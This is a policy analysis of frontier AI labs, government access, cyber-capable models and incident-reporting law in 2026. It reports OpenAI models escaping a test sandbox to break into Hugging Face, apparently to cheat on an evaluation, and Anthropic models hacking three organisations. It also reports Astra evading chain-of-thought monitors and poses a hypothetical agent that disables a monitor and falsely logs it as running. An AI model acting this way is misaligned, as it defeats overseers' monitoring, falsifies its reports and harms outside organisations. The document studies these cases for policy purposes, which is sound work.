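Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". For the time being, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Consumers and businesses therefore got the new model sooner, while many biologists had to wait for a separate programme for approved researchers. A cautious lab with no need for revenue might have delayed the launch until it had narrower safeguards.

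### The government moves to the front of the queue

In an executive order signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", the ones most capable of hacking. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

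The order rules out a compulsory licence. Labs that take part give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and officials help choose those partners. The government therefore gets the model first, selected companies second and the public last.

On 12 June the US administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government did not publish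 it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. It said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable from the market did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

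The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often, so satisfying the government inconvenienced ordinary customers. On 26 June officials approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

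The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan. OpenAI released it more widely on 9 July. By this point, showing the government a model before release was less voluntary in practice than it had been under the executive order. A lab could refuse, but it risked officials removing the model after launch, when customers had begun to depend on it.

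### Seeking help from a designated risk

Agencies dealt with Anthropic on Mythos throughout the dispute over its supply-chain risk designation. Anthropic listed the agencies it had worked with over the ten weeks to 30 June, as officials developed the approach in the executive order. The list included the Treasury, even though it had renounced Anthropic's products after Trump's February post, along with the Commerce Department, two White House offices and unnamed national security agencies.

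The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a risk in March. Under the June order, the NSA's director was to judge the abilities of models from every participating lab. Anthropic promised government partners early access to important new models, help from its staff with the tests, and computing power for joint research.

The Pentagon could reasonably want to examine a model it refused to rely on. If Mythos can break into military networks, the people who defend those networks need to know, whatever they think of Anthropic. Testing Mythos does not require a commander to trust that the next version will follow instructions. But officials also needed Anthropic's explanations, staff and reports of misuse, and relying on the company for these is harder to reconcile with the view that it might sabotage its own product.

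Mythos is now part of a wider programme. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that give approved security professionals stronger hacking abilities and less blocking. The Glasswing partners moved to a level called Specialized Access. Anthropic now lets organisations apply instead of relying mainly on invitations, but it still decides who qualifies.

### OpenAI releases a "Critical" model

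OpenAI faced the same choice in August and moved faster. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unfinished model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days later.

"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In one test by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when someone opened a web page in a well-protected browser.

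OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it added safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra tried this in none of the tests, while Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried it in 56 per cent.

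OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A small group of testers got its advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted defenders in its Daybreak programme. General access to the model began with selected Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users, businesses and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI rated the later GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" too, and that model refuses fewer requests only for organisations with the higher Red level of Daybreak access.

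The early release again had a downside for ordinary users. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but for a company using the model through its own software, the task would stop. This could disrupt a business that runs long automated tasks more than it would a consumer.

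Some of the monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade them, and Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI released its first "Critical" model to the public while one of the safeguards was becoming less reliable.

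### Does a government-only version count as a release?

Labs now routinely show models to the government before launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Anthropic promises officials access "before broad release", and Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launching it in July.

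Giving officials a model to test is different from supplying it for military operations. If operational use by the government does not count as a release, a lab could give the Pentagon a dangerous model without applying the safeguards its own framework requires.

OpenAI's framework offers some protection against this. The "Critical" threshold depends on what a model can do, not on who the customer is, and a model that reaches it needs "stronger safeguards during development and before release". OpenAI therefore has to secure such a model while building it, even if the Pentagon will be its only user. It is less clear that handing the finished model to the Pentagon counts as a "release" that requires the remaining safeguards.

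Applying the same safeguards would also be difficult. One of OpenAI's two aims for a "Critical" model is to stop malicious actors from using it to attack well-defended targets. A military cyber unit may want the model for such attacks. OpenAI could argue that a lawful military user is not a malicious actor. The framework would then permit a government version with few refusals, but OpenAI would still have to guard against the model acting on its own, which is a danger on any network.

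Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to leave a wider gap. According to GovAI, the policy's phrase "publicly deployed models" allows the regular risk reports to omit a version like Claude Gov. Anthropic has done more than that wording requires at least once, when it published a system card for Mythos Preview although only about 50 outside organisations had access.

The Mythos case also shows how a lab may justify weaker safeguards for a government. Anthropic treats careful selection of users as a partial substitute for blocking their requests. That works as long as Anthropic can watch for misuse and withdraw access, as it can with Glasswing partners. On a classified network it can do neither, so it has to rely much more on choosing users carefully.

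### The request to pause cryptography research

By late 2026 the question had moved from which customers should get a model to whether labs should keep exploring models' ability in the mathematics behind cryptography. Cryptography uses codes to protect online banking, private messages and state secrets. That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were improving at this mathematics faster than expected. The labs had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

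On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to stay within a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every lab had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports, saying it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*.

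On 2 December, the government issued two public warnings that were hard to reconcile. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the NSA said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, it called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out the difference.

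In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself and had "always existed". The labs said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

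The labs had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the labs restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They also did not name the affected algorithms or announce a pause, and they defended testing for such abilities as a way to give defenders time.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, made a similar case the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. People trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If American labs stop trying, a foreign lab may find a weakness and tell nobody.

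Her argument is strong where a replacement already exists, because banks and governments can switch sooner if they learn early that an old code is weak. Her argument is weaker for details of an attack, which could help thieves during the years the switch will take. The labs' compromise deals with part of this problem, since a company can switch to post-quantum encryption without knowing how the old kind fails. But a company that cannot switch everything at once needs to know which algorithms are affected, and the labs have not said.

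### The case for a head start and the case against

Early access helps defenders because attackers can use the same model to find flaws, and defenders need time to write fixes and persuade people to install them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories called this period "the defenders' window" in a letter published in August. The Glasswing results support the idea, but the public is safer only to the extent that the flaws have been fixed, and Anthropic's figure of 10,000 counts flaws found without showing how many have been fixed.

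The advantage is also brief. The public had a Mythos-class model within nine weeks, and rival labs soon had comparable ones. This is a reason to use early access quickly and to admit more defenders at the start, including small organisations. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, though officials would decide who gets access.

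The government has a special claim to early access because it defends the country's most sensitive systems. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it can benefit from flaws that nobody else knows about. During its 30 days with a new model, it could look for flaws to repair or to exploit. The executive order allows restrictions on how the government uses a model in that period, but outsiders can't tell whether they prevent offensive use, because the White House decided not to publish the framework.

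Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). VandeHei later reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, without naming them, and compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime". Officials may have had good reasons each time, but unless voters know which models were stopped and why, they cannot tell a safety decision from a favour to one lab or a punishment of another. Anthropic's treatment earlier in the year is a reason to take that concern seriously.

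A lab can keep the method of an attack secret and still disclose other things about it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unfixed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing useful about the contents. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not altered it. The labs could do the same with their cryptographic findings.

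The labs could sometimes prove that an attack works without explaining how. If the attack breaks a code completely, outsiders can check whether the lab's program recovers secret keys and forges signatures, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog's discussion of attacks that Anthropic published in July. An independent expert could instead supply the keys and messages and let the lab keep the program. But some attacks only make breaking a code somewhat faster, and experts would have to study the mathematics to confirm them. For those, the labs would need to admit a few cryptographers who work for neither a lab nor the NSA.

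## What a lab must disclose when something goes wrong, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic could largely choose, in consultation with the government, what to reveal about the weaknesses their models found in cryptography. A lab has less choice when its model causes harm, because several laws set a deadline for reporting it and name the officials the lab must tell. But most of these laws apply only after serious harm, and they give a lab little guidance about a failure on a classified network.

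### Six reporting rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, which it defines as four kinds of serious failure, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. The act applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

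The table compares the three state laws with the European Union's AI Act, the Pentagon's standard clause on cyber incidents and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rule for listed companies.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who must be told | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | "Catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity |
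| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or having reason to believe it | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same exclusion |
| Illinois SB 315 | Having reason to believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Same exclusion |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
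| Pentagon cyber clause | Discovering an incident that affects a contractor's unclassified systems holding protected defence information | 72 hours | The Pentagon | Separate rules cover classified systems |
| SEC rule | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days | The public, in a filing | The US Attorney General can delay the filing |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The lab must then tell a suitable authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction. In California and New York, the ordinary duty to report is "subject to" this urgent duty, so it is unclear whether a lab that has made the urgent report must also file the ordinary one.

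The states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model kills or injures someone.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

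A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

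The exclusion for lawful federal activity removes such activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, but the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control do not use that term. If the Pentagon lost control of a model and a soldier was injured, it therefore seems that the developer would have to report the incident, even if the military operation was lawful.

The laws let a lab redact its published safety framework or transparency report to protect national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. They don't give labs the same permission for the incident reports they send to the state. Instead, the states keep those reports confidential by exempting them from public-records laws. The states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

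Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act still covers a public chatbot that an army also uses, but not a version supplied only to an army. The exclusion refers to AI "systems", but the duty to report incidents applies to the underlying model, so it is unclear how the Act treats a fault that both versions share.

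The Pentagon's clause covers damage to computer systems and the information on them, and was not designed for a model that misbehaves. It may not apply to a prototype agreement unless the two sides write it in, because such agreements fall outside the normal procurement rules. Under separate industrial-security rules, contractors that run their own classified systems must promptly report cyber incidents on those systems to the Pentagon.

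The SEC rule applies to listed companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. It will also apply to Anthropic if the company completes its share sale. The rule covers unauthorised events on a company's own systems, so a faulty model would not usually trigger it. If immediate disclosure would endanger national security, the US Attorney General can delay it by a total of up to 120 days. An older SEC rule keeps classified information out of filings.

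Even so, a listed company may not mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet because it had described privacy failures in its filings as only a possibility after Google had found a flaw in its Google+ social network. A listed lab might face the same claim if it warned investors that its models "could" fail when it knew that one already had.

### A break-in that California did not count

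The state laws had an early test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

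No one was reported hurt, so only the provision on deception could plausibly have applied. California would have had to conclude that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. It would have fitted the break-in better, although OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had risen.

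OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. Days later, Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during testing (ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026)), and other companies then made their own disclosures (ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026)). Voluntary disclosure can therefore work, but the victims here were outside companies that could have gone public themselves. A lab has less reason to expect exposure when a failure stays inside a classified network.

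In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to go further and require labs to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers, during training and testing. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI could absorb the cost of stricter rules more easily than some competitors. That is a good reason to write the rules with smaller labs in mind, but early warning is no less useful. The request covered development, so it would not settle what a lab must report after delivering a model to the Pentagon.

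### A fault found on 1 February 2027

Suppose a lab supplies an AI agent that maintains computers on a classified network. On Monday 1 February 2027, the agent finds that a monitoring program is slowing it down. It switches the program off and writes in its log that the program is running normally. A lab engineer with a security clearance notices. The lab trained its public model in the same way, so a bank or hospital using that model could have the same problem.

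The next table gives the deadlines in two cases. In the first, the engineer finds the fault before it does any harm. In the second, the unmonitored agent has already shut down a cooling system that day, and a technician on the base has been burned.

| Deadline | Duty | Nobody is hurt | The technician is burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Urgent notice under the state laws | Only if the deception provision applies and the danger is imminent | Yes, if the incident still threatens lives |
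| 4 February | Reports to New York and Illinois | Only if the deception provision applies | Probably, as a loss of control |
| 4 February | Report under the Pentagon's cyber clause | Only if the contract contains it and the fault affects a covered system | The same |
| 5 February | SEC filing by a listed parent | Probably not | Probably not |
| 3 to 16 February | Report under the EU's voluntary code | No, since there is no serious incident | Probably not, since the system is only for military use |
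| 16 February | Report to California | Only if the deception provision applies | Probably, as a loss of control |

If nobody is hurt, whether the state laws require a report depends on the wording of their deception provision. It covers only a model that uses deception "against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. On a network like the one where Claude Gov runs, the Pentagon or a contractor operates the monitor, so the agent has deceived them and not the developer. OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on its classified service. If the agent switched those off, the provision would fit much better. A lab that keeps more control over a classified model could therefore have more to report.

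Finding the fault in the public model may not trigger the reporting deadline either. The lab's staff would naturally try to reproduce the behaviour in a test designed to bring it out, and the laws exclude that kind of test. A lab could then have good evidence that its public model will deceive its monitors without having an incident to report. The deadline would apply only if the model deceived its monitors in ordinary use, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

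The lab might also argue that the original event was lawful federal activity. This argument helps with the danger on the base, but not with the danger at the bank or hospital, because their use of the public model has nothing to do with the government. The laws have no rule for which danger counts when one fault creates both.

Europe comes closest to requiring an early warning. Under its voluntary code of practice, a lab must update the safety report it gives the AI Office if it learns something that seriously undermines its case that a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The fault in the public model could well require such an update, but a lab might hesitate to explain how it discovered the fault.

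If the technician is burned, the duty to report is clearer but harder to carry out. The engineer is an employee, and courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. But the engineer may be barred from telling the lab's lawyers if they lack clearances, so the people responsible for filing the report might not know that the deadline period has started. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but it does not cover cases where the employee who learns those facts is not allowed to share them.

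A state also cannot make a lab disclose what federal law forbids it to disclose. The lab could file a report with little more than a date and a general description of the fault, which might satisfy the requirement for "a short and plain statement". But the report probably would not satisfy the requirement to explain why the incident qualifies, because the lab would have to say that an incident on a classified network hurt somebody.

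If a lab has to choose between reporting an incident and protecting classified information, the penalties give it more reason to stay silent. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An engineer who discloses classified information can lose their clearance and career, and in some cases go to prison.

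### What the lab may tell its other customers

None of the three state laws requires a lab to warn its customers. The lab reports to the state, which keeps the report confidential but may share it with other parts of government. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" national security before sharing a report, while New York officials may choose whether to consider it. Customers cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law if a lab fails to report.

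The bank and the hospital therefore depend mainly on their contracts, and consumers depend mainly on general consumer law. A typical business contract requires the lab to tell the customer when someone steals the customer's data, but it may not require the lab to disclose a fault that has not yet caused a loss.

An engineer who learns of a fault in a model from an incident on a classified network can immediately tell the Pentagon and colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know. The details of the incident must stay on that network. It is less clear whether the fault itself is classified. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which hardly describes a flaw in a commercial product that the lab built and sells to everyone. But the lab knows about the flaw only because of the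 incident, and a detailed warning might reveal what the military was using the model for.

A cautious lab could have staff without clearances look for the same behaviour in the public model. The lab should be free to publish anything they find on their own. However, somebody has to tell them where to look, and that instruction could reveal classified information. The lab would be safer asking the Pentagon for an approved unclassified description, and safer still if the two had agreed in advance how quickly the Pentagon must provide one.

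The contract could restrict disclosure even if the fault is not classified. A standard defence clause forbids contractors from releasing unclassified information about a contract without an official's written approval. It is unclear whether the labs' classified-network agreements contain this clause or a similar one. The Intercept has obtained a partly redacted contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but in September it was still waiting for the other labs' equivalent contracts.

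The Pentagon may have a good reason to ask for a delay. The copy on its classified network will probably take longer to fix than the public model, and if the lab publishes the flaw before that copy is fixed, an adversary could learn how to disable the monitors on military systems. This might justify a delay of a few weeks, but the argument weakens the longer the hospital goes without a warning.

No secrecy rule forces the lab to keep selling a faulty product, so in the meantime it can protect its other customers by changing the public model without explaining why. This would stop new failures, but the bank would not know to check whether an agent had already switched off its monitors, and other labs with similar training methods would not learn of the danger.

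All three state laws also bar materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If the lab announced on 3 February that its agents could not evade monitoring, secrecy would be a poor excuse for the statement. If the lab said nothing, its older safety documents would still be online, and the laws leave it unclear whether a lab must correct or remove a statement that was true when published.

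*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could help states that have no reporting law. The reports would not reach the bank or the hospital, though, and New York could not share classified details it had never received.

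New York is also building up its enforcement. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit can pursue a lab that misses a deadline, but only if it learns that the deadline applied.

All three states also let a lab follow an equivalent federal reporting scheme instead, if officials designate one. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the federal scheme to include independent audits as well. California requires neither, so a lab there could report only to the federal government. A federal office with cleared staff could receive the full account of the 1 February incident more easily than any state office could. But the federal government might also be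 the lab's customer and have its own reasons for keeping the failure quiet.

### When a government version needs a public report

The state laws may require some disclosure about military models before anything goes wrong. A lab must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must include a summary of their tests for catastrophic risks. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and the definition doesn't exclude government customers.

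A military version could therefore need a public report, with redactions. Labs appear not to have published safety results for such versions, but this does not prove that any lab has broken the law. Claude Gov came out before SB 53 took effect, and fine-tuning a model for intelligence work may not count as modifying it "substantially". SB 53 lets large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial, so a lab has considerable freedom to treat a government version as a small variation on a public model it has already reported on.

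### Risk forecasts for the Pentagon

The Pentagon can learn about some dangers much earlier than the states. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept show that the July 2025 prototype agreements require Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". In this work, the labs try to predict how future models could fail or be misused. According to the contracts, labs have "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI, and their forecasts can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks.

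Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who called the arrangement a conflict of interest, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far contain little evidence and tend to stress dangers that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She said the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were a reason to question whether these companies should help design guardrails. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments, and warned of labs taking over "the arbitration of risk determinations with life-or-death consequences".

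A lab has a reason to bias its forecasts. The Pentagon may buy more of the lab's products if the lab warns that China will soon have a dangerous model, and the lab may lose sales if it warns that its own next model will be unreliable. The Pentagon can compare forecasts from four competing labs, but all four gain if officials believe that the military needs more AI.

The case for the briefings is that labs see early results from unfinished models months before outsiders can test them. For example, the labs' early warning about cryptography gave officials time to prepare. An independent assessor could not have given that warning without access to unreleased models.

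Khlaaf's objection is much stronger against treating the forecasts as a safety assessment than against holding the briefings at all. The readable part of the contracts does not require the Pentagon to accept what a lab tells it, and officials can test a finished model themselves. But the public cannot see the forecasts, so outsiders cannot later check whether a lab predicted a failure correctly, overlooked it or kept quiet about it. The clause also does not require the lab to give its other customers the same warning, though a hospital using the next model may face the same risks.

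### Grok's public failures and xAI's contracts

The Pentagon doesn't need a special briefing to learn about the most visible consumer failures. xAI's chatbot Grok has had two that made headlines around the world, and both happened within weeks of a decision about using it in the military.

| Date | Grok in public | xAI and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Grok praises Hitler in posts on X and calls itself "MechaHitler" | |
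| 12 July 2025 | xAI apologises | |
| 14 July 2025 | | The Pentagon announces xAI's prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million |
| Late December 2025 to January 2026 | Users get Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children | |
| 12 January 2026 | Britain's media regulator opens an investigation | Hegseth says that Grok will soon join GenAI.mil |
| 23 February 2026 | | Axios reports a deal to use Grok on classified systems |

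The July award came six days after the antisemitic posts. Officials had presumably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared, but they could still have postponed xAI's share. The following month, the Pentagon told NBC News that several frontier models had produced questionable outputs, that it would manage the risks during the prototype stage, and that these risks did not justify excluding the technology.

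xAI gave a technical explanation for the posts. It blamed a change to the code and instructions around the bot, which made Grok echo extremist posts by users, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. If that is right, a government version without those instructions would not have had the same problem. But the episode also showed that xAI could release a change to millions of people without noticing what it would do. A military buyer should care about that, since it depends on the same company to test the next version.

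The Pentagon's decisions in 2026 are better evidence of how it weighs such failures, because both failures had happened by then. Hegseth announced Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking the chatbot over the images. The classified deal followed six weeks later. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at other agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety before the deal. There is no public sign that either failure delayed the deal or changed its terms, though unpublished terms might require extra testing.

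The Pentagon does not publish how Grok does on the tasks it will perform, such as analysing intelligence reports. If it did, an official could reasonably argue that Grok should be judged on those results and that image generation has little to do with them. Anthropic, by contrast, lost its place within days of refusing a contract term, even though Hegseth had just praised its model. Three days before announcing Grok's arrival, Hegseth had told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and the decision on Grok was consistent with that order.

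Even if all three state laws had been in force, neither of Grok's failures would have counted as a critical safety incident, because neither came close to the threshold for death, injury or catastrophe. Stricter reporting rules would not have changed the outcome, since the Pentagon already knew what had happened. In July 2026 Warren asked the Pentagon how it compares the accuracy and soundness of different companies' models before choosing one for a task. The answer would help show whether a lab's public record influences that choice.

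## Who can check a lab's military work

The Pentagon has not publicly answered Warren's question about how it compares models. Many people, including Warren, have some power to check a lab's military work, but very few can both see how a model behaves on a classified network and stop its use. The table compares them.

| Overseer | What can they see? | What can they stop? | What have they done or failed to do? |
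|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's safety staff | No prompts at Anthropic; at OpenAI, perhaps some | The next model; at OpenAI, perhaps single requests | An Anthropic executive questioned one use of Claude, and the Pentagon held it against the company |
| The lab's directors | What managers may tell them | A contract or a release | No known case of directors stopping a military use |
| Other employees | Almost nothing | Nothing directly | Google left Project Maven after a 2018 protest but signed a classified agreement in 2026 despite another |
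| Outside evaluators | A model before release, but rarely its military use | Nothing on their own authority | US and British institutes published joint tests of two public models in 2024 |
| Pentagon testers | The model and its tasks | Approval for operational use | Officials would not say in 2025 how they had vetted four labs' models |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly everything, unless the Secretary intervenes | Nothing directly | Criticised Hegseth's use of a messaging app in 2025 |
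| Congress | What officials hand over or a committee subpoenas | Funding and, by passing a law, particular uses | Warren asked for the contracts twice without getting them |
| Courts | Evidence in a lawsuit, including secret evidence | Unlawful acts, if the right person sues | One court blocked the boycott of Anthropic; another upheld its exclusion |
| State auditors | The lab's unclassified work | Nothing directly | Illinois's audits start in 2028 |
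| The press | Leaks and released papers | Nothing directly | CNN revealed an AI error months after it nearly led troops to board a ship |

### The lab's own staff and directors

A security clearance does not guarantee that a lab can see the military work it supports. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support secret projects, but the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

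An Anthropic executive is known to have asked about a particular operation only once, and the question hurt the company. Emil Michael cited it as one reason he thought Anthropic had become a threat. He did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and the government's papers do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence or the operation's legality. Safety staff at other labs could reasonably conclude that asking such questions is dangerous.

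OpenAI says its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop" on its classified service. On 23 March, Warren (2026) asked Sam Altman how much of the queries, data and outputs those researchers could see, and how OpenAI would find out that someone had crossed a red line. She also asked whether the researchers had to be involved before the Pentagon used the model or might only hear about it afterwards, and whether they could block a use. Researchers who hear only afterwards are closer to auditors than to a safeguard. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

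Directors can tell a chief executive to refuse a contract, but they depend on managers for information, and managers are not allowed to discuss classified work with a director who lacks the right clearance. OpenAI has one director who knows military and intelligence work well, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until 2024. His experience should help him ask good questions, though an outsider might wonder how hard he would press former colleagues. Altman has admitted that OpenAI rushed its February agreement, and no public account shows that its directors reviewed the terms before he signed.

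### Employee protests, from Maven to 2026

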